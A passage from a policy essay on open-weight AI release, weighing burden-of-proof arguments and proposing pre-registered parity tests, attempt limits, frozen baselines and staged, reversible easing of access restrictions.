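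An August 2025 essay in AI Frontiers would put the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. It argues that society doesn't limit electricity or the web over speculative harms, and that others can also prevent misuse, such as banks that block suspicious payments and suppliers that control dangerous materials. It also claimed that even the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages. After Mythos Preview, that claim is hard to defend for hacking, but the argument about the burden of proof doesn't depend on it.

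Astral Codex Ten argues against banning open weights before they have done serious harm. Governments react strongly after disasters, so a wave of AI-assisted hacking would lead to restrictions long before the internet collapsed. The same is probably true of biological attacks, since AI would make attackers twice as effective before it made them a thousand times as effective. The writer acknowledges that an early warning might never come, because biological attacks are so rare and AI is improving so fast. The writer expects open weights to prove unsustainable, but thinks their supporters should get the chance to show otherwise.

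These arguments are strong, especially those about power and dependence, and a parity test can't address them because they would still apply if open models were years behind. They imply that developers should sometimes release a model even though it adds risk. A developer that accepts them should say openly how much risk it is adding and why the benefits are worth it, instead of claiming that open models have already caught up. The argument for waiting until the first disaster also works better for future releases than for past ones, because a ban can't recall copies already downloaded.

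### Rules that make an early declaration harder

AI Frontiers opposes most restrictions but accepts that governments could require outside tests before release, if necessary, and a written record of the decision. People who disagree about when to restrict a model could still agree on how to test for parity.

The first safeguard is to fix the tests, the margin and the method of combining results before anyone sees a score. The six-test example shows how much the method matters. For each rule, the table gives the chance of passing an open model that is really 10 points worse than the withheld model, and the chance of passing one that is equally good.

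| Rule for declaring parity | Chance that the weaker model passes | Chance that the equal model passes |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the six tests | 26% | 98% |
| One test, named in advance | 5% | 46% |
| All six tests separately | almost 0% | 1% |
| All 600 tasks combined into one test | 5% | 98% |

Combining the six tests is best here because they measure the same skill. It is as fair to an equal model as picking the best result, and much less likely to pass a weak one. Tests of different skills should stay separate because a good average can hide a weakness, as it did with exploit-writing in the earlier example.

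Fixing the tests in advance doesn't stop a developer from choosing easy ones, so somebody else should choose them and check that an older, plainly weaker model fails them. The tests will also go out of date, so the rule could allow changes, provided the testers make them before running the next open model and rerun the withheld model on the new tasks.

Held-out tasks lose value with use, because the developer learns something even from a pass or fail result. The rule should therefore limit the number of attempts. If it allows four a year, testers can hold the total chance of a false pass at or below 5% by keeping the chance for each attempt at 1.25%. Each attempt then needs about 50% more tasks. The extra tasks are expensive, especially in biology, but a developer that wants a quick answer can help pay for them.

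Freezing the baseline would stop the series of small releases, but the baseline would become unrealistic as open models improved. One solution is to limit the total increase since a fixed date as well as the increase from each release. An outside body could raise the limit after confirming that attackers had the stronger ability. A developer's own open releases shouldn't count towards its case for a higher limit, because it could then use one release to justify the next.

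The rule also needs a default for mixed or inconclusive evidence. Keeping the restriction is safer, but a company that profits from exclusive access could exploit that default by running only 20 tasks and getting an inconclusive result. So the rule should fix the number of tasks as well as the margin, and give the developer a deadline, perhaps three months, to run a larger test after an inconclusive one. If the developer misses the deadline, it should have to give more vetted defenders access. For a decision to publish weights, the restriction should stay until a test is conclusive.

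Easing restrictions in steps makes mistakes less harmful. Anthropic already does this to some extent. Help Net Security reports that in the company's early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, with cyber blocks down by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. The company says the safeguards are as robust as before, so Anthropic may have become better at recognising harmless requests. Business customers outside the verification programme can also use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security, a product that scans code for flaws. If either change leads to misuse, Anthropic can reverse it.

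The risk from small steps towards wider access can add up, as it can with a series of small releases. Each step should have a condition for reversing it, such as a set number of confirmed attacks, and developers should measure the total increase in risk against the frozen baseline. Özcan and colleagues suggest that the weights of some advanced models might one day go only to verified users. That would be safer than publishing the weights, but a single leak would have the same effect as publishing them.

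The developer should publish the weights last, if at all. By then it would have records of how people tried to misuse the model while it was available under monitoring, though these wouldn't show what attackers could do by fine-tuning it.
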